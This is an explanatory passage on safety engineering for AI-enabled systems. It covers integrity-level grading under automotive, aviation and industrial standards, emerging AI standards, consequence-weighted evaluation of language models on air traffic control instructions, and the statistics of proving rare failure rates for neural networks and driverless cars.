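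Take a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, and suppose it spends 5 percent of its driving time where someone could step into its path. A missed pedestrian may die, so severity is 3. Exposure is also 3. If an attentive driver is at the wheel and at least 99 in 100 such drivers would brake in time, controllability is 1:

3 + 3 + 1 = 7, which is ASIL A

Now remove the driver. Nobody in the car can brake, and few pedestrians could jump clear, so controllability is 3:

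3 + 3 + 3 = 9, which is ASIL C

If the driverless car works only in city centres, exposure rises to 4 and the level rises to D. The neural network and its error rate are the same in all three cases.

Yu and colleagues explain that exposure and controllability both feed into the probability of the harm. Roughly,

rate of harm = *f* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

where *f* is how often the car would miss a pedestrian who steps out, *e* is the share of time in which somebody could, and *c* is the share of drivers who would avoid the collision. With the attentive driver, *e* × (1 − *c*) is at most 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. With no driver it is about 0.05, a hundred times as much. To keep the rate of harm the same, the engineers would have to make *f* a hundred times smaller, which is what the two extra levels are meant to reflect.

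The level for the car with a driver depends on the driver staying attentive, but drivers may stop watching after the system has braked well for months. If only 95 in 100 drivers would then brake in time, controllability is 2 and the level should be B.

The ASIL also covers only malfunctions. ISO 21448 assigns no ASIL to functional insufficiencies, such as failing to detect the woman in the dark coat. For these, the team has to set its own acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of collisions per hour of driving, and then show that the car meets it.

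### Failure-rate targets in aviation and industry

Aviation ties its levels to explicit numbers. For large passenger aircraft they are:

| Worst effect of the failure condition | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries, or a large loss of safety margin | 10⁻⁷ | B |
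| Major: a significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | None | E |

One failure in 10⁹ hours is one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Smaller aircraft can have less demanding targets.

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). It gives each level two ranges, because some protective functions act only occasionally and others work all the time:

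| Level | Acts on demand: probability of failing when needed | Works continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The level depends on how much the function has to reduce the risk. Suppose pressure in a tank would reach bursting point once every 10 years, and the owner and regulator will tolerate a burst once every 20,000 years. The relief system may then fail on at most one in 2,000 occasions, a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴, so it needs SIL 3.

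By these ranges, a typical network is far from the higher levels. The detector in SMIRK, the emergency-braking system built in a driving simulator, is allowed to miss up to 7 percent of nearby pedestrians. If each miss counted as one failure on demand, the detector would only just qualify for SIL 1. The comparison is rough because a car gets more than one image of each pedestrian.

### Why engineers grade software by rigour

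Engineers can compare a relief valve's failure rate with its target because they have records of how often valves fail. They have no comparable rate for ordinary software because it fails through design errors, not wear. They also cannot run a program for a billion hours before the first flight to measure one.

The level therefore determines how much work the standards require. Under DO-178C, the current version of the aviation software standard, a level D program has to meet 26 objectives and a level A program 71, and someone other than the developer has to check 30 of those 71. Higher levels also require stricter testing. At level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at level A they must show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome. IEC 61508 recommends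 more demanding techniques at higher levels too. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

No calculation shows that meeting 71 objectives limits failures to one in a billion hours. Engineers accept the link because careful work removes design errors and software developed this way has a good service record.

A learned component fits neither approach. Unlike ordinary software, it has an error rate that engineers can measure on test data, but a usable test set is far too small to demonstrate a rate near 10⁻⁹. The activities used in place of a failure rate for ordinary software reveal little about a trained network.

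Code coverage is the clearest example of a software measure that shows little about whether a neural network works correctly. The runway-alignment network has 2,290 adjustable parameters, but the program that runs it is a few loops that multiply and add. One image executes nearly every statement, and a few more would cover the decisions in the code. A network with random parameters would get the same coverage score, even though it would steer the aircraft off the runway.

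Requirements tracing also fails, because nobody can trace a network's parameters to particular requirements. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, lists this among the gaps in the current approach to certification.

The conventional activities are still worth doing on the surrounding code because they can catch a program that reads the image in the wrong order or rounds the parameters badly. They don't show whether the parameters themselves are any good.

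### Grading software by its degree of control

MIL-STD-882E takes a slightly different route for software. The standard warns that the failure probability of a single software function is very hard to determine, so it replaces probability with the amount of control that the software has. Severity and control together give a criticality index, where 1 requires the most work:

| What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
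|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: controls hazardous equipment, and nothing can intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to intervene, or an operator must act at once on what the software displays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: another system or a person must complete the command | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: supplies information that an operator may use | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
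| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the team analyses the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carries out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 it can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 it can also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires no safety-specific work.

This grading suits AI-enabled systems because assessors can apply it without knowing the error rate. For example, the severity for the sepsis alert for premature infants is catastrophic because an infant could die. If clinicians may ignore the alert, the software is influential and gets index 3. If the hospital requires them to start treatment whenever the alert sounds, the software becomes semi-autonomous and gets index 1, even though the model hasn't changed.

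Under the military standard, a pedestrian-braking system is arguably semi-autonomous with an attentive driver and autonomous without a driver, but both versions get index 1 because someone could die. ISO 26262 put them two levels apart. The military standard gives much less credit for a person who might step in, which seems wise where that person has little else to do and may stop paying attention.

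The team still faces the earlier difficulty once it has its index. Index 1 differs from index 2 only in requiring code analysis, from which the team would learn almost nothing about a neural network.

### What the AI standards ask for instead

Standards bodies have been trying to fill this gap for several years. The main documents stood as follows in late 2026:

| Document | Covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
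| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety and AI in general | Published January 2024; still current in August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Successor to TR 5469, with requirements | Under development in 2025 listings |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
| EASA Concept Paper | AI in European aviation | Issue 2 from March 2024; comments on a proposed Issue 3 closed in August 2026 |
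| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed European specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Published for comment in November 2025 |

ISO/IEC TR 5469 divides the making of an AI component into acquiring data, learning from the data, and producing outputs. For each stage, engineers choose the properties that the component needs, such as robustness, and the methods that could demonstrate them. As a technical report, it sets no requirements, but TS 22440 is meant to add some. ISO/IEC registered the first part of TS 22440, "Requirements", as a project in May 2024. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the second part would cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions.

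ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Engineers who follow it derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, manage each dataset through its own lifecycle, and assemble an argument that the component is safe enough. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a provisional type of document that ISO has to review after three years. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) cites ISO/PAS 8800 and describes general methods for checking AI components, but has no mandatory requirements.

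Aviation has the most detailed list. The 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, contains dozens of objectives. Some of them take over the work of the conventional activities, roughly like this:

| Conventional activity | What EASA's objectives put in its place |
|---|---|
| Trace requirements to code | Define the operating conditions as measurable parameters; write quality requirements for the data |
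| Measure code coverage | Check that the datasets suit those conditions; verify that the model is stable across all of them |
| Review the design | Record how the model was trained; show that the training is reproducible |
| Test against requirements | Test on a separate dataset; give numerical bounds on how well the model generalises, and check them |
| – | Monitor inputs, outputs and confidence in operation |

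Much of the assurance that used to depend on the code now depends on the datasets. This focus is appropriate because the data determine what the network does. But checking a dataset against a list of parameters such as light, rain and runway type can't reveal a condition that nobody thought to include.

EASA concedes that there are not yet accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It therefore planned at first to accept machine-learning components on aircraft only at level C or below, and not to let designers lower a component's level. The draft ED-324 also stops at level C. SAE International and EUROCAE explain that engineers still start with a functional hazard assessment, and cannot use the document if the resulting level is higher than C. Air traffic systems on the ground have separate scales, and EASA's limit for them was one step stricter than the draft's.

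In effect, both documents cap the permitted severity of a failure because nobody can yet bound its probability. This is sensible, but it excludes the runway-alignment network, which needs level A. Neither document offers a route to approval for applications in which a wrong output could destroy an aircraft.

The draft also covers only supervised learning that finishes before release. A second edition is meant to add other techniques, such as reinforcement learning. Progress has been slow. The joint committee dates from 2019 and published SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a review of whether existing standards suit machine learning. A ballot in 2025 drew about 1,800 comments on the draft, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives the new date of 31 December and still lists the document as a draft.

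The proposed Issue 3 of EASA's concept paper (EASA, 2026) extends its coverage to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, including operations with no person present. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says its proposed specifications would initially limit how critical an AI system may be and rule out learning during operation.

The agency also grades AI tools by how much people rely on them, much as the American military grades software by how much control it has. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) suggests that a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output for safety without such a check, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. Under this rule, a language model that drafts a hazard table would need little qualification only if engineers checked every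 entry, and that check wouldn't cover hazards the model left out.

### Weighting errors by consequence

An integrity level applies to a whole function, but errors within that function can differ greatly in their consequences. A network that mistakes a van for a lorry and one that mistakes a child for a shadow may have the same accuracy. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in October 2026, Chang, Pham and colleagues built a test that scores errors by their consequences. It replaces the simpler scoring in the group's earlier *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026).

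The test requires a language model to identify the action and details in each of 500 real radio instructions from American and European air traffic control. Chang and colleagues asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious it would be to lose each type of detail, and turned the answers into weights. The callsign (the flight's name on the radio), altitude and runway each have a weight of 1. A heading has 0.8, a condition such as "after passing RIVER" has 0.5, and a radio frequency has 0.4.

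They then compared two ways of combining the weights. With *w* for the weight of a detail, and *m* equal to 1 if the model got it right and 0 if not, the formulas are

linear score = Σ*wm* / Σ*w*

geometric score = exp[Σ*w* ln(ε + *m*) / Σ*w*]

where ε is 0.00001 and keeps the logarithm defined when *m* is 0. In the linear score, several correct minor details can make up for a wrong altitude. The geometric score is meant to prevent that. Suppose the controller tells flight BAW123 to climb to flight level 250 after passing RIVER, and the model gets one detail wrong:

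| Wrong detail | Share of details correct | Linear score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The condition | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| The altitude | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Across 200 model outputs, controllers' ratings of acceptability correlated more strongly with the geometric score (0.68) than with the linear score (0.59) or F1, a standard unweighted measure (0.44).

These are the results for three of the eight models, without examples or extra training:

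| Model | Unweighted F1 | Weighted F1 | Geometric score | Instructions with everything correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.737 | 0.768 | 0.541 | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.667 | 0.699 | 0.487 | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.308 | 0.330 | 0.109 | 8.0% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that standard measures overestimate how reliable the models are. Their figures support this, but the scores drop because of the geometric formula, which does not let correct details make up for wrong ones. Adding the weights alone raised every model's score, so the models were, if anything, slightly better at the important details.

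The size of the drop also depends on the choice of ε. With ε at 0.01, losing the condition in the example would give 0.40 instead of 0.10. Chang and colleagues tried other values and found that the main rankings of the models stayed the same, so the score is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. The last column is easier to interpret. It shows that even the best model got fewer than half the instructions entirely right. Budget limits kept the team from testing every current commercial model, so newer ones may do better.

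A further test covered readbacks, in which the pilot repeats the instruction and the controller listens for mistakes. The models classified 1,000 constructed readbacks as correct or as containing a high, critical or extreme risk. GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus were about equally good at telling correct readbacks from wrong ones (79.4 and 77.8 percent), but GPT-4o mini rated the risk too low in 45.9 percent of cases, compared with 4.9 percent for Qwen-Plus. Rating the risk too low is the more dangerous kind of error, and an ordinary accuracy figure would not have shown this difference.

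Counting only underestimates is not enough, because a model can avoid them by rating everything as high risk. Controllers would soon learn to ignore such a model. Among the models that had no rules or examples in the prompt and no extra training, Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest underestimate rate, 3.1 percent, but it assigned the right risk level only 24.4 percent of the time.

The weights represent severity, and Chang and colleagues warn that they do not express the probability of an accident. The penalty for a missing condition is always 0.5, whether or not another aircraft is waiting at the same altitude. The readback set deliberately contains 100 examples of each type, so it can't be used to estimate real error frequencies. To estimate risk from these scores, engineers would still need to know how often each error occurs in live traffic and how often somebody catches it.

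### Do risk scores leave out people and organisations?

Whether somebody catches an error depends on training, workload and trust. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, argue that current risk formulas have no explicit place for how well the AI, its operators and the organisation fit together. They start from a common definition of risk as a set of scenarios *s*, each with a likelihood *f* and consequences *c*, and add a factor for socio-technical alignment, STA:

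R = STA × {⟨*s*, *f*, *c*⟩}

The factor ranges from 0 to 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, a lower value reduces it to reflect a good fit, and a higher value increases it to reflect a poor one. The factor combines three judgements: how transparent the AI is, how competent the operators are and how far they trust it, and how strong the organisation's safety culture and training are.

Flehmig and colleagues give the example of a station that supplies ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic emergency shutdown. The designers then consider adding a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data. On the usual calculation, this lowers the risk because the AI misses fewer leaks. Flehmig and colleagues argue that the additions also complicate the operators'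 job. If the monitor and the AI disagree, operators who haven't been trained for that may hesitate or ignore a correct warning.

The concern is sound, but the new factor is a doubtful way to deal with it. Flehmig and colleagues do not calculate a value for the hydrogen station, and they accept that their case study does not validate the formula. The scale is also lopsided, because a perfect fit could bring the risk close to zero while the worst possible fit could only double it. Operators who ignore every warning could increase the risk far more than that.

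They also acknowledge that the ordinary formula can already include these effects, though analysts may overlook them. Assessors can account for them in the likelihoods, or in ISO 26262's controllability if they consider how drivers behave after months with the system. Suppose the AI warns of 90 percent of leaks and operators act on 95 percent of the warnings, so they deal with about 86 percent of leaks in time. With the monitor, the system warns of 97 percent, but confused operators act on only 85 percent of the warnings. They now deal with about 82 percent of leaks in time, so the supposedly safer design is worse. Multiplying this result by an alignment factor would count the confusion twice. The team needs a realistic figure for how operators respond, which it could get by watching them use both designs in a simulator.

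## Estimating how often a learned component fails

The runway study rated how severe each failure of its neural network would be, but gave no figure for how often one would happen. Engineers can estimate this directly by testing the network and counting the failures. This works for common failures, but when failures are as rare as the aviation targets require, the count will almost always be zero, and engineers then have to work out how low a failure rate the successful tests support.

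### What failure-free testing proves

Suppose a component fails with probability *p* on each test, and the tests are independent. The probability that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A component with a high *p* is unlikely to get through a long run, so engineers look for the value of *p* at which such a run would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

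If a learned component completes *n* tests without a failure, engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that its failure probability is at most 3/*n*. The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up from 2.996. After 300 tests without a failure, for example, the bound is 1 in 100. The true probability may be far lower, but the tests alone cannot show that.

Paul and colleagues tested the runway network on 26,396 images and reported average errors rather than passes and failures. Even if none of those images counted as a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/26,396, or about 1 in 9,000 per image. The simulator recorded one image per second, so at that rate the test set covers just over seven hours of operation, and the bound allows about four failures in every ten hours. To support a target of one failure in a billion hours, the network would need to run for three billion hours without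 a failure, which would take one aircraft about 340,000 years flying continuously.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if a system has run for *n* hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about 50 percent. One way to get this figure is to assume that, before the test, every hourly probability of failure from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of another *n* hours without failure is then (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which is close to one half for any large *n*.

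### From flight software to driverless cars

In 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to observe a failure in flight software that processes ten inputs a second. If the software may fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour flights, the failure probability per input must be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that rate, a single failure would take over a million years on average to appear when testing one copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

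Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from the progress they make while debugging. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

One exception is a system that receives only one input a month and can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the system needs only about 16 days of testing to reach the same target. This might help with a shutdown system that rarely has to act, but not with a camera network, which processes images continuously.

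According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but it also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that engineers can scientifically justify "relatively modest".

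*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applied the formula to driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. It would take 100 cars 12.5 years to cover that distance, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

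The required distance grows if somebody dies during the test. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the fleet must drive about 435 million miles. With two deaths, it becomes 6.30 and the distance rises to about 580 million miles. Measuring the death rate takes many more miles than putting an upper limit on it. If *x* is the number of deaths, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96/√*x* as a share of the rate, so a margin of 20 percent requires 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

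Other mileage estimates vary widely because they are for different goals. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) quotes Volvo's estimate of 5 billion miles to prove a 50 percent improvement on human drivers, and Mobileye's estimate of 30 billion to prove a 99.9 percent improvement. It objects that such models rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This inaccuracy matters little for the figure of 8.8 billion miles, which assumes 96 deaths, but it matters for any fleet with fewer than about ten deaths.

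### What robotaxi mileage can now support

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first estimate. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
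|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

For the first row, the published figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even with so few events, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Waymo leaves out crashes for which it couldn't obtain a police report in time, but dozens of serious crashes would have to be missing to close the gap.

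The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, made its own comparison of driverless cars and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries, over about 50 million driverless miles. Companies must report far more minor bumps than ordinary drivers do, so the researchers read each crash report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Across all companies, only 22 percent of 736 crashes met that standard. The underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, adds that the driverless vehicles were seldom the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash.

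Together, these figures support the claim that Waymo's service has had fewer injury crashes, including serious ones, than average human drivers on surface streets in the cities it serves. They don't yet support a claim about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even zero deaths over that distance would fall just short of showing a lower death rate with 95 percent confidence. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes.

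The figures also don't cover motorways, where Waymo has driven little, or snow, which its current cities rarely get. They don't apply to other operators. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for those companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

The mileage is also far too small to show that a system meets an aviation target. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 271 million miles take about 9 million hours. Even if the cars had never crashed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, over 300 times the limit for a catastrophic failure in an airliner. That bound would apply to the whole service, including its sensors and remote human assistants, so it would be little help in estimating how often any one neural network is wrong.

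### Conditions that learned components break

The 3/*n* bound holds only if engineers draw the tests at random from real use, the tests are independent, each result is judged correctly, and the system doesn't change. Bloomfield and Rushby call meeting these conditions very demanding even for conventional software with a target failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A neural network makes all four harder to meet.

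An operational profile describes the inputs a system will receive and how often it will receive each kind. The runway test set has a poor profile because its developers collected similar numbers of images in each of four conditions, so about a quarter show night, a quarter show morning, and the rest are split between the other two. An airline that lands at night 5 percent of the time, and otherwise equally often in the other three conditions, would get an average loss of 3.9 from this network, while a freight operator that lands at night 90 percent of the time would get 14.5. Nobody can write down a full profile for a camera, because it would have to give the probability of every possible image.

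Good test design can also conflict with random sampling. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) studies a NASA system that steers an uncrewed aircraft along a runway by camera. The tool used in the study chooses new test cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, where each test is most informative. This finds failures efficiently, but the failure rate among such cases does not directly estimate the rate in normal use. One training set contained only typical runs from the start of the runway, so tests drawn from the same source would never include an aircraft that joins the runway halfway along.

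The test images are not independent because consecutive images are nearly identical. A simulated run in He and Schumann's study took about three minutes. If the runs behind the runway test set were equally long, its 26,396 images would come from about 150 runs. In the worst case, the component either succeeds on every image from a run or fails on every one, so the effective number of tests is 150 and the bound rises from 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 50.

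Test results are easy to judge in a simulator, which records the aircraft's true position, although somebody still has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. For tests on real roads, people have to label the images. If an annotator and the network both overlook a woman in a dark coat, the test will record the network's miss as a correct answer. Annotators who make one mistake in 1,000 labels cannot confirm a failure rate of one in a million. Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

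The last condition, that the system stays unchanged, is hard to meet because developers improve neural networks by retraining them. Strictly, every retraining resets the count of failure-free tests to zero. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Its statistics are therefore better evidence about the service's history than about the version on the road today.

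### From single images to dangerous events

Missing a pedestrian in a single image is usually harmless, so engineers need the probability of a dangerous run of misses. Suppose the network misses pedestrians in 1 percent of the images that contain them, and the car hits someone only if the network misses them in ten images in a row. The probability of ten misses in a row would be 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰, if the misses were independent, but it is 1 in 100 if the network always detects a person in either all ten images or none.

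The true figure depends on how likely a miss is to follow another miss:

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Probability of missing all ten images |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent misses) | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 50% | 1 in 51,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 260 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

The network's miss rate is 1 percent per image in every row, so that rate alone is almost useless for estimating the risk. The lower rows are more realistic for a camera network.

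Correlation has the opposite effect when a single error is enough to cause harm. Suppose the network reports a pedestrian who isn't there in 1 percent of images, and the car brakes hard each time. Over ten images, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.6 percent if the errors are independent, but 1 percent if they always occur together. So engineers can't make their estimate safe by assuming the highest or the lowest correlation for every hazard.

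A sequence of errors can be dangerous even if it includes no missed detections. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle in Arizona. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown", and never established where she was heading. The system would have scored well on a test that only counted the images in which it detected something.

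Errors on single images can also make a system look worse than it is. He and Schumann compared two networks for their runway system. One had a slight bias when the aircraft was on one side of the centre line, and the other made large errors when the aircraft was far out on the opposite side. The system steered the aircraft satisfactorily with either network because the controller tolerated the errors.

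Counting whole runs or encounters is therefore better, and it also removes most of the correlation between tests, but each test takes longer. If each run takes three minutes in real time, 3,000 runs without a failure would take 150 hours and support an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per run. A bound of one in a million would require three million such runs, which would take about 17 years on one computer.

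### Estimating by scenario

Random testing wastes most of its effort on easy cases. Engineers can instead divide the operating conditions into scenarios, test each one separately, and weight the results by exposure, the share of real use that each scenario makes up:

P = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *wₖpₖ*

where *w* is a scenario's share of encounters and *p* is the probability of failure in it. These figures for a pedestrian detector are illustrative:

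| Scenario | Share of encounters | Failure probability | Contribution, per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 |
| Dusk, ordinary clothing | 4.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 4.9 |
| Dusk, dark coat | 0.1% | 1 in 50 | 20 |

The total is about 34 failures per million encounters, and the rarest scenario, people in dark coats at dusk, accounts for more than half. A random sample of 10,000 encounters would include only about ten such people, and the network would probably detect all of them. If the team instead stages 1,000 encounters of this kind, it can expect about 20 failures, enough for a usable estimate.

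The result is only as accurate as the weights. If pedestrians in dark coats at dusk make up 1 percent of encounters in winter, the total failure rate rises about sixfold even though the network hasn't changed. Exposure can be hard to measure because few traffic records include what pedestrians were wearing.

Situations missing from the catalogue also need a weight. Nobody has tested them, so a cautious assessor must assume that the system could fail in all of them. The team can estimate their share by checking a random sample of real encounters against the catalogue. If all 30,000 encounters in a sample fit the catalogue, the upper limit on the unlisted share from the 3/*n* formula is 1 in 10,000, or 100 per million encounters, three times the total from the table. Further testing of the listed scenarios would not reduce this part of the bound.

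### Rare events in simulation

A simulator can make dangerous situations common. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in 1 of every 100,000 encounters. The engineers program the simulator so that it happens in half of them, and then correct for this by giving each resulting crash a weight:

weight = real frequency / simulated frequency = 0.00001 / 0.5 = 1/50,000

If 10,000 simulated encounters produce 100 crashes, all of this kind, the estimated crash probability is

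P = (100 × 1/50,000) / 10,000 = 1 in 5 million

Without importance sampling, the engineers would need about 5 million encounters on average to see one crash. The technique requires far fewer tests, but it works only if the engineers know which situations are dangerous and how often they occur in reality. The estimate leaves out any dangerous situation that the simulator never generates.

The simulated world also has to resemble the real one. A camera network may respond differently to a computer-drawn coat than to real cloth under a street lamp. If it misses the drawn coat once in 1,000 encounters and the real one once in 100, the estimate for that situation will be ten times too low, and running more simulations will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Engineers can check for such differences by repeating some of the simulated cases on a test track, but they can't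 repeat very many, and the rarest ones are often too dangerous to stage.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, combined simulation with a physical test track to assess Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies they tested for, and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also uncovered previously unknown unsafe scenarios. The simulator would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to reverse the finding that this system is worse than a human driver, but much smaller errors could change the result for a system with a crash rate close to a human's.

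### Too little data or too much noise

An estimated failure rate can be uncertain because there is too little evidence. Engineers call this epistemic uncertainty, and more tests reduce it. Suppose a network misses 2 of 100 pedestrians in thick fog. The 95 percent confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 0.2 to 7 percent. With 200 misses in 10,000 cases, the interval narrows to between about 1.7 and 2.3 percent.

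The extra tests give a better estimate of the miss rate, but they don't lower it. Whether more training would lower it depends on why the network misses people. The National Academies distinguish gaps in the training data from an ambiguous signal, as when an object is distant or hidden by rain, smoke or dust. If the training set had few foggy images, adding more should help. But if fog has reduced a person to a few grey pixels that could equally be a post, more training can't recover the missing information. This irreducible uncertainty is called aleatoric.

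The noise is irreducible only for a given sensor in a given position. A radar may detect the person through the fog, and a car that slows down gets a clearer image as it approaches. A team that mistakes noise for a shortage of data will keep collecting images when it should change the sensor or the speed limit. The team can tell the two apart by adding training data in steps and checking whether the miss rate on separate test images keeps falling. If the rate levels off, noise is a likely cause, although a network that is too small or badly trained can produce the same result.

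### Loss of performance at a new site

A change in the mix of cases can raise the failure rate at a new site, as with the wheelchair users outside the hospital. Engineers can predict this increase by changing the exposure weights. Suppose a network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays finds 95 percent of cases in patients who can stand for the X-ray and 80 percent in those who must stay in bed. At a hospital where 90 percent of pneumonia patients can stand, it finds 93.5 percent of cases. At one where only 40 percent can, it should find 86 percent. If the second hospital measures only 75 percent, the mix of patients does not explain the other 11 percentage points, and the team has to look for another cause, such as a different X-ray machine.

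Waymo opened its public service in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to Los Angeles in 2023. By June 2026 it had 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.86 in Los Angeles. A forecast for Los Angeles based on the Phoenix rate would have underestimated injury crashes by about a third.

Human drivers also have more injury crashes in Los Angeles than in Phoenix, 2.49 per million miles compared with 1.95, so harder streets explain part of the increase and the driving software is not necessarily worse there. Waymo had 71 percent fewer injury crashes than local drivers in Phoenix and 65 percent fewer in Los Angeles, but with only 50 to 60 crashes in each city, a gap of that size could easily be chance. IIHS found a much larger difference in the earlier data, with 76 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco.

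Early results from a new site can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is. In Austin, where the service had just started, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's figures, which run a year and a half longer, show 84 percent fewer injury crashes there. The two studies count different kinds of crashes, and the early sample was too small to be conclusive.

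A local trial before full use gives some protection. If a hospital tries the network on 300 of its own pneumonia cases and the network misses none, the hospital can put an upper bound of 1 percent on the local miss rate. A small hospital may need years to collect that many cases.

### Prior confidence and staged deployment

The prediction that a system has an even chance of repeating its failure-free run assumes that engineers know nothing else about it. They know much more about conventional safety-critical software because they have examined its design and construction. Bloomfield and Rushby propose expressing this knowledge as a probability. Engineers who are 95 percent confident in their assurance work believe there is a 5 percent chance that the system contains any faults. Failure-free testing adds to this confidence.

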